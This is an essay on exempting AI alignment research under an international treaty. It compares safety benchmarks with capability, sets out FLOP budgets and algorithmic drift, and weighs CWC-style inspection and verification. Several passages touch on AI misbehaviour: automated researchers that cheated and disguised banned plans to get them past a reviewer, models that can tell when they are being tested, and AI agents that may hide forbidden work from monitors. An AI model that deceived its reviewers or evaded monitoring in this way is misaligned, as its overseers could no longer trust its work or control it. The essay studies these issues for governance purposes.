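Ren, Basart and colleagues examined in *Safetywashing* (2024) whether common safety tests measure anything distinct from capability. They reduced the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, to one capability score per model, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, zero means no relation, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

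| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
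| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability, and that verbal argument was a poor guide to which ones. The choice of formula also mattered, since two standard measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations with accuracy of 95.5 and 20.1 per cent. For comparison, the average correlation among the capability tests was 67.5 per cent. An official deciding from a written proposal whether a project is really about safety would have to rely on the same kind of verbal argument.

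The study compared finished models, so it shows that a developer can raise many safety scores by building a more capable model, not that alignment methods make models more capable. This is still a problem for a purpose test, because a company could continue ordinary development and truthfully report that its safety scores had improved.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" defines safetywashing as presenting capability gains as safety progress. It suggests three reasons this happens: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and scientists want grants. A treaty exemption would add a stronger incentive, because a company would need the safety label to train large models at all.

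Companies could claim the label truthfully. Scher and colleagues point out that automating alignment research was the goal of a team OpenAI has since disbanded and remains a key focus of Anthropic's alignment scientists. Almost anything that makes a model a better researcher serves that goal. Inspectors can expose a chemical weapons maker that claims to be testing masks if it has no masks, but an AI company that claims to be doing alignment research will usually have some alignment research to show them.

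Later studies found a less consistent link between safety and capability. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a computer over long tasks, found that more capable models generally behaved more safely, though capability alone was not enough. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, found that greater capability brought little or no safety benefit within two model families. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm, where a higher score is safer.

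In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models. In one test, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether they are unsafe. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test when they covered both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they covered just the safe ones. The correlation for safe records had been 0.85 when only nine models had been tested. The 2024 correlations come from 26 models, so some of them might also differ in a larger or newer sample.

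Safety tests often rank the same models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 tests and found that safety tests with the same label did not rank models consistently, unlike capability tests with the same label. Safety may have many dimensions, so this doesn't necessarily mean the safety tests are bad, but a treaty body could not use any single score to decide what counts as safety research.

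### Exempt, license or forbid

People who fear that a treaty would severely hinder alignment research want generous exemptions. One proposal, Plan A, calls for an international deal to slow AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the deal would spread development over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year.

*Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by a co-author of the plan, puts the chance of a great future at roughly 95 per cent if the world carries out a ten-year version of the plan well, 50 per cent with ten years of harsh compute caps and no carve-outs for safety research, and 20 per cent with no slowdown.

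The co-author wants capable models during a slowdown for two main reasons. The models could do much of the alignment research themselves, and findings from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones. For example, if researchers had made a long safety effort before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, they would have had to discard most of the results.

The odds are one person's guesses, and the co-author's capped scenario differs from the well-run plan in other ways besides lacking carve-outs. If the odds are right, an exemption is valuable, but a crude cap without one is still much better than no slowdown. The capped scenario has no carve-outs because its regulators cannot tell safety research from capability research, a problem that a purpose test would have to solve. One remedy the post favours is to make all training code and algorithms public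 so that outside experts can examine them. By the post's estimate, this would leak 38 per cent of total AI progress to secret projects.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that restraint helps alignment research. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with systems at each level of capability before new ones replace them. This argument is compatible with the view that alignment research needs capable models, because researchers benefit from having both the models and the time to study them. A treaty that capped models at a fairly high level of capability would provide both, while a very low cap would provide time but perhaps not the models that researchers most need to study.

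Case-by-case permission, as in MIRI's carve-outs, lets officials examine the experiment itself and not just its stated purpose. The earlier draft's *Article VIII* would also have a research division answer scientists' questions about what is allowed, so a team would not have to guess whether its project was legal.

The difficulty is deciding what an applicant must prove. The campaign group PauseAI would allow training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety can be guaranteed. That condition is too strict for alignment research, because a team that could already guarantee its model's safety would have little left to study. A more sensible permit would require the team to show that it can contain the model during the experiment.

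Others want bright-line rules that don't depend on judgments about purpose or outcome. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post, argues that a ban on "whatever could cause extinction" would take effect too late, and that companies would exploit its vague wording as they exploit tax law, following the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose. It argues instead for liability regardless of intent, as in American export controls, and for precise thresholds like those for nuclear material, such as 8 kg of plutonium.

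The plutonium figure is a weaker precedent than it looks. International inspectors use it to plan their checks, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states hold much more than that for peaceful purposes. Nuclear law therefore also relies on a purpose test.

Bright lines can also forbid work that should be allowed. The post mentions systematic deception, purely as an illustration, as a capability that a ban might cover. Such a ban would outlaw even a tiny model organism built to deceive.

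A limit on computation would be easier to enforce than a purpose test, because nobody would have to judge motives and a company would gain nothing by calling its work alignment. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* describes a ban on all compute-intensive AI research, which inspectors could check through declarations and site visits without seeing anyone's algorithms. But the ban would stop safety research that needed a large model, and it would not prevent a small team from discovering, with little computation, a training method that made every future model more capable.

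### Judging research by its effects

Since motives are hard to verify, a treaty could restrict projects based only on their effect on AI capability, as MIRI's limits on research largely do. An effect test handles the three example projects better than either purpose clause. It would usually allow the interpretability study and a small model organism, and it would restrict the training method if the gain in capability was large.

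But nobody knows a method's effect for certain until someone tries it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Its inventors were mainly trying to improve machine translation. By the time an experiment reveals a gain like that, the researchers cannot unlearn the method. The lawyer's objection to bans based on outcomes therefore applies here too, though less severely, because regulators could still stop the method from spreading.

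Trying new methods on small models first would reduce the risk. The team could train one small model with the new method and another with the old one, using the same data and number of FLOP, and compare their skills. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often ignore voluntary norms of this kind, but a treaty could make the comparison compulsory. A small trial would still miss effects that appear only in larger models.

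Someone other than the developer would have to choose the tests. In the test of agent records that Wang and colleagues examined, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 real models under the official scoring formula. A company with a treaty exemption at stake would have a strong incentive to look for similar weaknesses in a capability test to make its gains look small.

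The treaty would also have to specify how large a gain is acceptable. A limit of zero would forbid most research on training methods, including much of the useful alignment work. A higher limit would allow small gains, and these add up. If methods improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a method that cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 is worth about one month of progress. Twelve such methods would together cut it by a factor of 1.1^12, or about 3.1, slightly more than a year's progress. The limit would therefore have to cover the combined gains from all exempt projects, as the CWC's one-tonne limit covers all Schedule 1 chemicals together.

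*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research works does little harm, unless safety work also advances capability. The result depends on invented scenarios about catastrophe, so its exact figures are of little use for a treaty. But it supports having regulators measure how much safety research advances capability before they promise researchers a fixed share of computing power.

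Effects other than capability also matter. *Position* (2026) warns that governments could use alignment methods for censorship, but it opposes halting alignment research because badly aligned systems already harm people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the technique would help malicious users. This is a weak check because researchers may judge their own work too generously, but it takes little effort and gives reviewers something to challenge.

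A sensible exemption would require both a direct alignment purpose and a capability effect below a set threshold. Without the purpose test, a company that wanted a larger chatbot would have the same claim to exceed the treaty's limits as an alignment team. The interpretability team would usually qualify, and so would the model-organism team if it could contain its model. The training team could begin with small trials but would have to stop, or accept much closer supervision, if the model's skill increased too much.

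This combination would sometimes block valuable safety work, perhaps including reinforcement learning from human feedback when it was new.

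## Whether caps, named sites and inspections would work for alignment research

The CWC does not rely on purpose alone. A defence laboratory may make only limited amounts of agent, at a named site, and inspectors compare its records with what they find there. An AI treaty could restrict exempt alignment research in the same way, which would give inspectors something to measure besides motives. The published drafts contain parts of such a scheme but not the whole. Translating the CWC's limits into computing terms gives roughly this:

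| CWC limit | Computing counterpart | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals | A yearly FLOP budget for each state | A company that trains large models all year under an alignment label | Better methods, which make each FLOP go further |
| Single small-scale facility | One named computing site with a limit on its chips | Large exempt runs anywhere else | Hidden clusters, and methods that staff take away |
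| Laboratories making less than 100 g | Small experiments that nobody declares | Nothing, though it saves inspectors' time | Cheap discoveries with large effects |
| The "needs" test | Review of whether a run is larger than its safety question requires | A huge model trained to answer a question that a small one could settle | Excessive runs that a team justifies with a question about large models |

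### A yearly budget

Suppose a treaty let each state use 10^23 FLOP a year for exempt training, a tenth of the threshold above which MIRI's draft bans a single run. Inspectors could add up the compute used in a state's exempt runs much as they add up its nerve agents. A company that kept training large models under an alignment label would soon use up the state's allowance, and nobody would have to prove the company's intent.

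The CWC limits stocks as well as yearly production, and a yearly computing budget would need a similar second limit because training accumulates. A team with a budget of 10^23 FLOP a year could put 10^24 FLOP into one model over ten years without exceeding it. Ten states with the same budget could do this in one year by passing the model between them. The treaty should therefore count all the compute ever used to train a model, whoever supplied it.

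A single total also counts different kinds of training equally, just as the CWC counts a kilogram of mustard gas the same as a kilogram of sarin. Training a new model with 10^23 FLOP produces one that is weak by current standards, but using the same compute to retrain a frontier model from before the treaty could make a strong model stronger. The two would need separate allowances.

### How fast the budget drifts

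An exempt budget of 10^23 FLOP becomes less safe over time under a ban at 10^24, because developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so the same computation produces a more capable model each year. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after log 10 / log r years the exempt budget is enough to train a model that would have needed 10^24 FLOP at the start.

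Estimates of r vary a great deal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C. It modelled this score as C = k log F + b, where F is the training FLOP, k is how much capability rises with extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods and data. When b rises by Δb, the computation needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the computation needed fell by a factor of about six a year. For the models with the best methods at any given time, the factor was about nine.

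The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an older study that found a two- to sixfold gain each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls after someone first reaches it. That is close to the measure a treaty would need, since the worry is that a small exempt run will match a larger forbidden one.

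| Estimate | Yearly gain | Months until 10^23 FLOP does the work of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 40 to 15 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times | 15 |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | 9 times | 13 |
| MIRI, median across capability levels | 16 times | 10 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 7 |

None of these figures is solid, but 60 times a year is probably too high, and 6 is not a pessimistic assumption. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models and got gains ranging from 1 (no drift at all) to 50 times a year. MIRI's results for individual capability levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and that newer models do more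 computation when they answer, which training FLOP leave out. The post's author reran the analysis without two suspect models and got 44 times instead of 60, with the median unchanged, but expected the true figure to be about 20. Even the critic predicted that the training computation needed to match one strong model's score would fall by a factor of about 13 in a year.

### Why the drift should be slower under a treaty

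All these rates come from a period when thousands of people were free to look for better methods and had more computing power every year. A treaty that restricted such research would slow the drift, so the rates are better read as upper bounds. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10 per cent and the logarithm of the yearly gain fell in proportion, the 15 months would become about 13 years. The guess is speculative, and AI systems that can do research might replace much of the lost labour.

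A cap on computation should also slow the drift directly, because some methods help much more in large runs, which the cap would prohibit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves about 10 per cent at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes of this kind.

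Measurements on small models support the same conclusion. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9 times a year. At that rate, the exempt budget would take about three and a half years to match what training at the ban's threshold achieves today. The experiment covered only the first stage of training and used fairly easy tests, so it may well understate the gains.

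Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress probably comes from better data. If so, a treaty that restricted algorithms but ignored data would let much of that progress continue. An alignment team that carefully filtered its training data for lies might produce a more capable model as well as a more honest one.

Weaker models can also learn from the outputs of stronger ones, which helps them catch up quickly. Under a ban they could still learn from models built before it, but with no new frontier models to copy, exempt models should gain less this way as they approach the old frontier.

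Methods could also improve before the treaty takes effect. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022 to 2025. More computation also lowers the loss, so better methods may not account for all of the acceleration. Still, a budget that came into force two years after negotiators agreed on it could allow much more than they intended.

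A kilogram of sarin, by contrast, is as poisonous now as it was when the CWC took effect in 1997. If chemists invent a deadlier agent, members can add it to Schedule 1, but existing stocks don't become any deadlier. The one-tonne ceiling has therefore never needed adjusting for progress.

A computing budget would need regular adjustment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel revise the limits whenever a model reaches a given test performance with less computation than before. After a sixfold gain in efficiency, the panel would cut the exempt budget from 10^23 to about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Researchers could still train models as capable as before, but the cut would be more restrictive for experiments that still need the same amount of computation, such as retraining an existing large model for a fixed number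 of steps.

Pretraining loss is easy to measure, but Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A panel that relied on loss alone would miss gains from that stage, where much alignment training also happens.

MIRI would deal with drift differently, through its whitelist of training techniques. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the list would probably allow only methods that existed before the treaty. This would largely stop drift from new algorithms in monitored runs, but every exception for a new alignment method would allow some drift again.

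### One named site

At the speed MIRI assumes, only three or four H100s running all year would use up the 10^23 FLOP budget. A site with 1,000 H100s could use it up in 28 hours and break the 10^24 FLOP ban in under two weeks.

An inspector who came once every two years, as OPCW inspectors have come to Porton Down, would therefore be little use at a large computing site. The treaty could instead limit the exempt site's computing power, much as the CWC limits vessel size. With only the computing power of 32 H100s, a forbidden run would take a full year, and inspectors could count the chips about as easily as they measure a vessel. But a legitimate run of 10^23 FLOP would take more than five weeks, which is a long time to lose if the team then discovers a mistake. A larger site with permanent monitoring would suit researchers better but cost much more to supervise.

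A single site would in one respect work better for alignment research than for chemical defence, because researchers at many universities could use it remotely, without the transport that sharing nerve agent with a second laboratory requires. But remote users could also download the finished models unless the site prevented it. Unlike 50 g of nerve agent, which a laboratory can use only once, a downloaded model can be copied for everyone else.

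Naming the site would also make violations easier to prove, as it does under the CWC, because inspectors who found a large training run anywhere else would not have to argue about its purpose. They would still have to find the run. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent research describes simulations by Robi Rahman of training spread over many clusters, each too small to trigger monitoring. Someone could exceed 10^26 FLOP this way with just under $4 billion of hardware, which a government could afford but a rogue professor could not. Lower limits would cost less to evade.

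### Experiments too small to declare

Under MIRI's draft, training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP need no approval. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could perform about 50 such runs in a year, or 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is five times the exempt budget imagined here for a whole state. Under the CWC, the grams that small laboratories make without declaring them count towards the state's one-tonne limit. A computing budget that counted undeclared runs in the same way would be mostly guesswork.

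Small experiments can also matter far more than small batches of poison, because every other developer can use a good training method, while the harm from 90 g of nerve agent is limited by the quantity. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett which found that about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took no more than roughly 10^21 FLOP to develop. An exempt budget of 10^23 FLOP would cover about a hundred projects of that size, and any one of them could fit under the 10^22 FLOP limit for undeclared work.

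Many ideas that work in small runs fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance frontier AI have to test their ideas at a scale that is easier to detect. Undeclared experiments would therefore produce more promising ideas than proven ones.

A treaty should probably leave these experiments alone anyway. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, and searching for them would mean inspecting many ordinary businesses and universities. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also treat activities that need little computation as negligible. That works for their aim of slowing a few large companies by restricting how much computing power they spend on making AI more capable, but less well for a treaty that also tries to stop new methods from appearing.

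### How large a run does the question need?

At a chemical site, inspectors can calculate how much agent filter testing requires by multiplying the number of tests by the amount each one uses. For an alignment experiment, they would have to work out how large a model the research question requires, and recent research suggests that many questions require only a small one.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and the leaking of private information. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed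 between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. These methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced human researchers, though the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas.

An H200 calculates at about the same speed as an H100, so 30 minutes comes to roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP. All 1,601 methods that the agents proposed would together have needed about 3 × 10^21 FLOP of training. That is 3 per cent of the exempt budget, and less than MIRI's draft would allow in a single run without approval. (The figure leaves out the computation for the agents themselves and for testing the results.)

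Retraining a much larger model can also take little compute. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Anthropic does not publish the model's size, but if it had a trillion parameters and each example were 2,000 tokens long, one pass through the data would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

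Much useful alignment work would therefore fit under a tight cap, provided researchers could use existing strong models. A reviewer could reasonably refuse a request for 10^23 FLOP to study ordinary sycophancy if the team had not yet tried a small model.

The team might reply that small models are the wrong ones to study. Chen and colleagues found that their methods still worked on larger models, but these were only 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. DeepSeek's V3 has about 100 times as many parameters as the largest original. The agents also reduced all ten problems together in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, which is encouraging, but those models are still much smaller than V3.

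Other limits of the study support the team's reply. It covered only failures that existing tests can measure, and did not check whether the improvements survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear first in more capable models, before anyone has written a test for them, and others to appear only when an agent works for days. Experiments on such failures would need stronger models, longer runs or both.

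Researchers can imitate part of the problem at a small scale. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier study in which agents looked for ways to train a stronger model under the supervision of a weaker one, as humans may one day have to do with AI systems smarter than themselves. After 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, the agents had recovered 97 per cent of the performance lost by using the weak supervisor. But both models were ordinary, and a system much more capable than its supervisors might behave differently.

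A practical "needs" test would let teams train larger models in steps. A team that showed an effect at 10^20 FLOP could go on to 10^21, and then to 10^22 if the result changed with size. This would catch a company that asked for a frontier model straight away, but not one that worked up to one by posing a series of plausible questions. It also would not settle an honest disagreement about whether the last step was worth the danger.

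The treaty review would also have to check for both gains and losses in capability. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following, but had no reason to reject methods that raised them.

### What leaves the site

A laboratory that uses or gives away a gram of nerve agent has one gram less. Inspectors can watch the remaining stock burn and know that it is gone.

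Unlike a chemical, a training method is not used up when someone uses it, and a team that shares it still has it. A researcher who remembers how it works can leave an exempt site carrying nothing and explain it to a new employer. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. Model files are easier to guard because they are large, but deleting one does not show that no other copies exist.

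The CWC faces a milder form of the problem. Many chemists know enough to make a nerve agent, but the treaty still works fairly well because they also need ingredients, equipment and somewhere to use them. For AI, the scarce input is computing power, so a leaked method is most dangerous if many people have unmonitored chips. If a method made training ten times as efficient, anyone with 10^23 FLOP could do what previously took 10^24, including at sites that had never claimed an exemption.

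This creates a conflict over publication. Published results let other governments judge whether exempt work is defensive, as the Iranian chemists' paper on Novichok-type compounds did. Safety results also do little good if only one company knows them. But a paper that explains how to make models more obedient may also explain how to make them more capable, and nobody can withdraw that knowledge once it is published.

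A journal or treaty body could usually allow immediate publication of descriptions of a flaw, tests that detect it and evidence that a popular method fails, but delay new training methods until someone had compared their effects on safety and capability. Meanwhile, exempt sites in other countries could receive the methods in confidence, so that a safety improvement didn't remain one state's secret. Publishing capability tests would also need care, because a developer can train a model to do well on them.

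Scher lists review before publication as one possible check and suggests using automated classifiers to speed it up. While results are under review, other developers may go on using a less safe method. A government could also use a review with no deadline to keep useful results from another government.

Plan A, the proposal for a slowdown with public algorithms, depends on governments monitoring every cluster large enough to use those algorithms dangerously. In a December comment in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) argued that this condition may soon fail. The comment cites Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP, though a reply noted that the largest ones may have used more. A cluster of 16 H100s would need 200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the smallest undeclared sites do not yet pose this threat. Medium-sized hidden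 clusters are a more immediate worry, and each published improvement to the algorithms would make them more capable.

### Who could check an exempt site

Scher's 28 ways of verifying research restrictions fall into four groups. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for watching declared organisations, five for checking what declared chips are doing, and three for slowing the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. An exempt alignment site would be a declared organisation with declared chips, so most of the second and third groups would apply to it. (Two mechanisms in the second group concern chip design and manufacture, which an alignment site would not do.)

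| What inspectors need to know | Mechanisms that could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the run that the team declared? | Registration of research plans, records on request, AI review of code, resident auditors | Inspectors have to be sure that the reviewing AI saw all the code |
| Does it use a new method or make the model more capable? | Review of training code and data, tests for unexplained capability gains | Some models can tell when someone is testing them |
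| Are AI agents doing forbidden research there? | Monitoring of prompts and outputs | Users or models may disguise the work |
| Are staff taking methods elsewhere? | Secure workrooms, monitored computers, signed statements from several employees, interviews, protection for whistleblowers | People remember what they learn |

Several of these measures have precedents. The CWC gives inspectors the right to interview staff and see records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. That is a better model than occasional visits for a site that could use up its yearly allowance in a day.

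Scher thinks automated review of code and AI outputs would be among the best ways to monitor declared organisations, because it could protect trade secrets and call in a human only when it found something suspicious. But at an exempt alignment site, the system would flag new training algorithms, which the site exists partly to invent. Human inspectors would have to review many of these flags themselves, and they would need to understand the research well.

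Automated researchers would make this harder. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those the agent disguised a banned plan to try to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder could be more difficult to catch.

Inspectors would also need to know where all the computing power went. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all restrictions on AI research depend on this, since a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a system in which companies would log every computing job with its user, chips and data, and classify it as capability work or not. Any job that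 made AI more capable would count as capability work, even if it also improved safety. An outside auditor would check the totals, and the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classified as capability work.

This resembles the OPCW's bookkeeping more than anything in the MIRI draft does, and it doesn't require inspectors to judge what a researcher intended. But it might not be accurate enough for a strict ban. Dean and Larsen think that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all computation, a company that performed 10^26 FLOP a year could hide 6 × 10^24, six times the size of the run that MIRI would forbid. Dean and Larsen designed the system to slow large companies down, and a 6 per cent error is tolerable for that purpose. An exempt site with a few dozen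 chips would be much easier to audit.

### Chips are easier to inspect than ideas

Al Ramiah and colleagues name the CWC and the OPCW among the models for their proposal, along with nuclear treaties and export controls. They take the general idea from these models that law, verification and cooperation between institutions can together control a dangerous technology. Scher borrows particular powers, such as interviews and short-notice inspections.

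*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines whether the necessary equipment exists. Large training runs need physical infrastructure and a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and FLOP can be counted. In these ways chips resemble the vessels and stocks that OPCW inspectors examine. Software has identified AI training from power use and similar signals with 95 per cent accuracy, but only in cooperative data centres where nobody was trying to fool it. Inspectors cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone.

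The tools a treaty would need most are the least developed of the 20 that Ansari reviewed. They include meters built into chips, mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware that enforces a limit by itself. By one estimate Ansari cites, built-in controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Ansari argues that these controls don't have to be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering, which is similar to the standard nuclear inspectors use.

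MIRI's researchers are working on tools that could be ready sooner. One device would record an encrypted fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre, so that auditors could check the data later without reading it at the time. Another method repeats a model's calculations exactly, to confirm that a site ran the model it declared. Both could make it harder to run secret jobs at an exempt site or send out the results over its network, but neither would stop researchers from taking ideas elsewhere.

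A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on chip counts, resident inspectors and audited logs. These might be enough for a small alignment site whose host government wanted to prove its honesty. They would leave much more room for cheating at a company's main data centre, where exempt work shared chips with thousands of other jobs.
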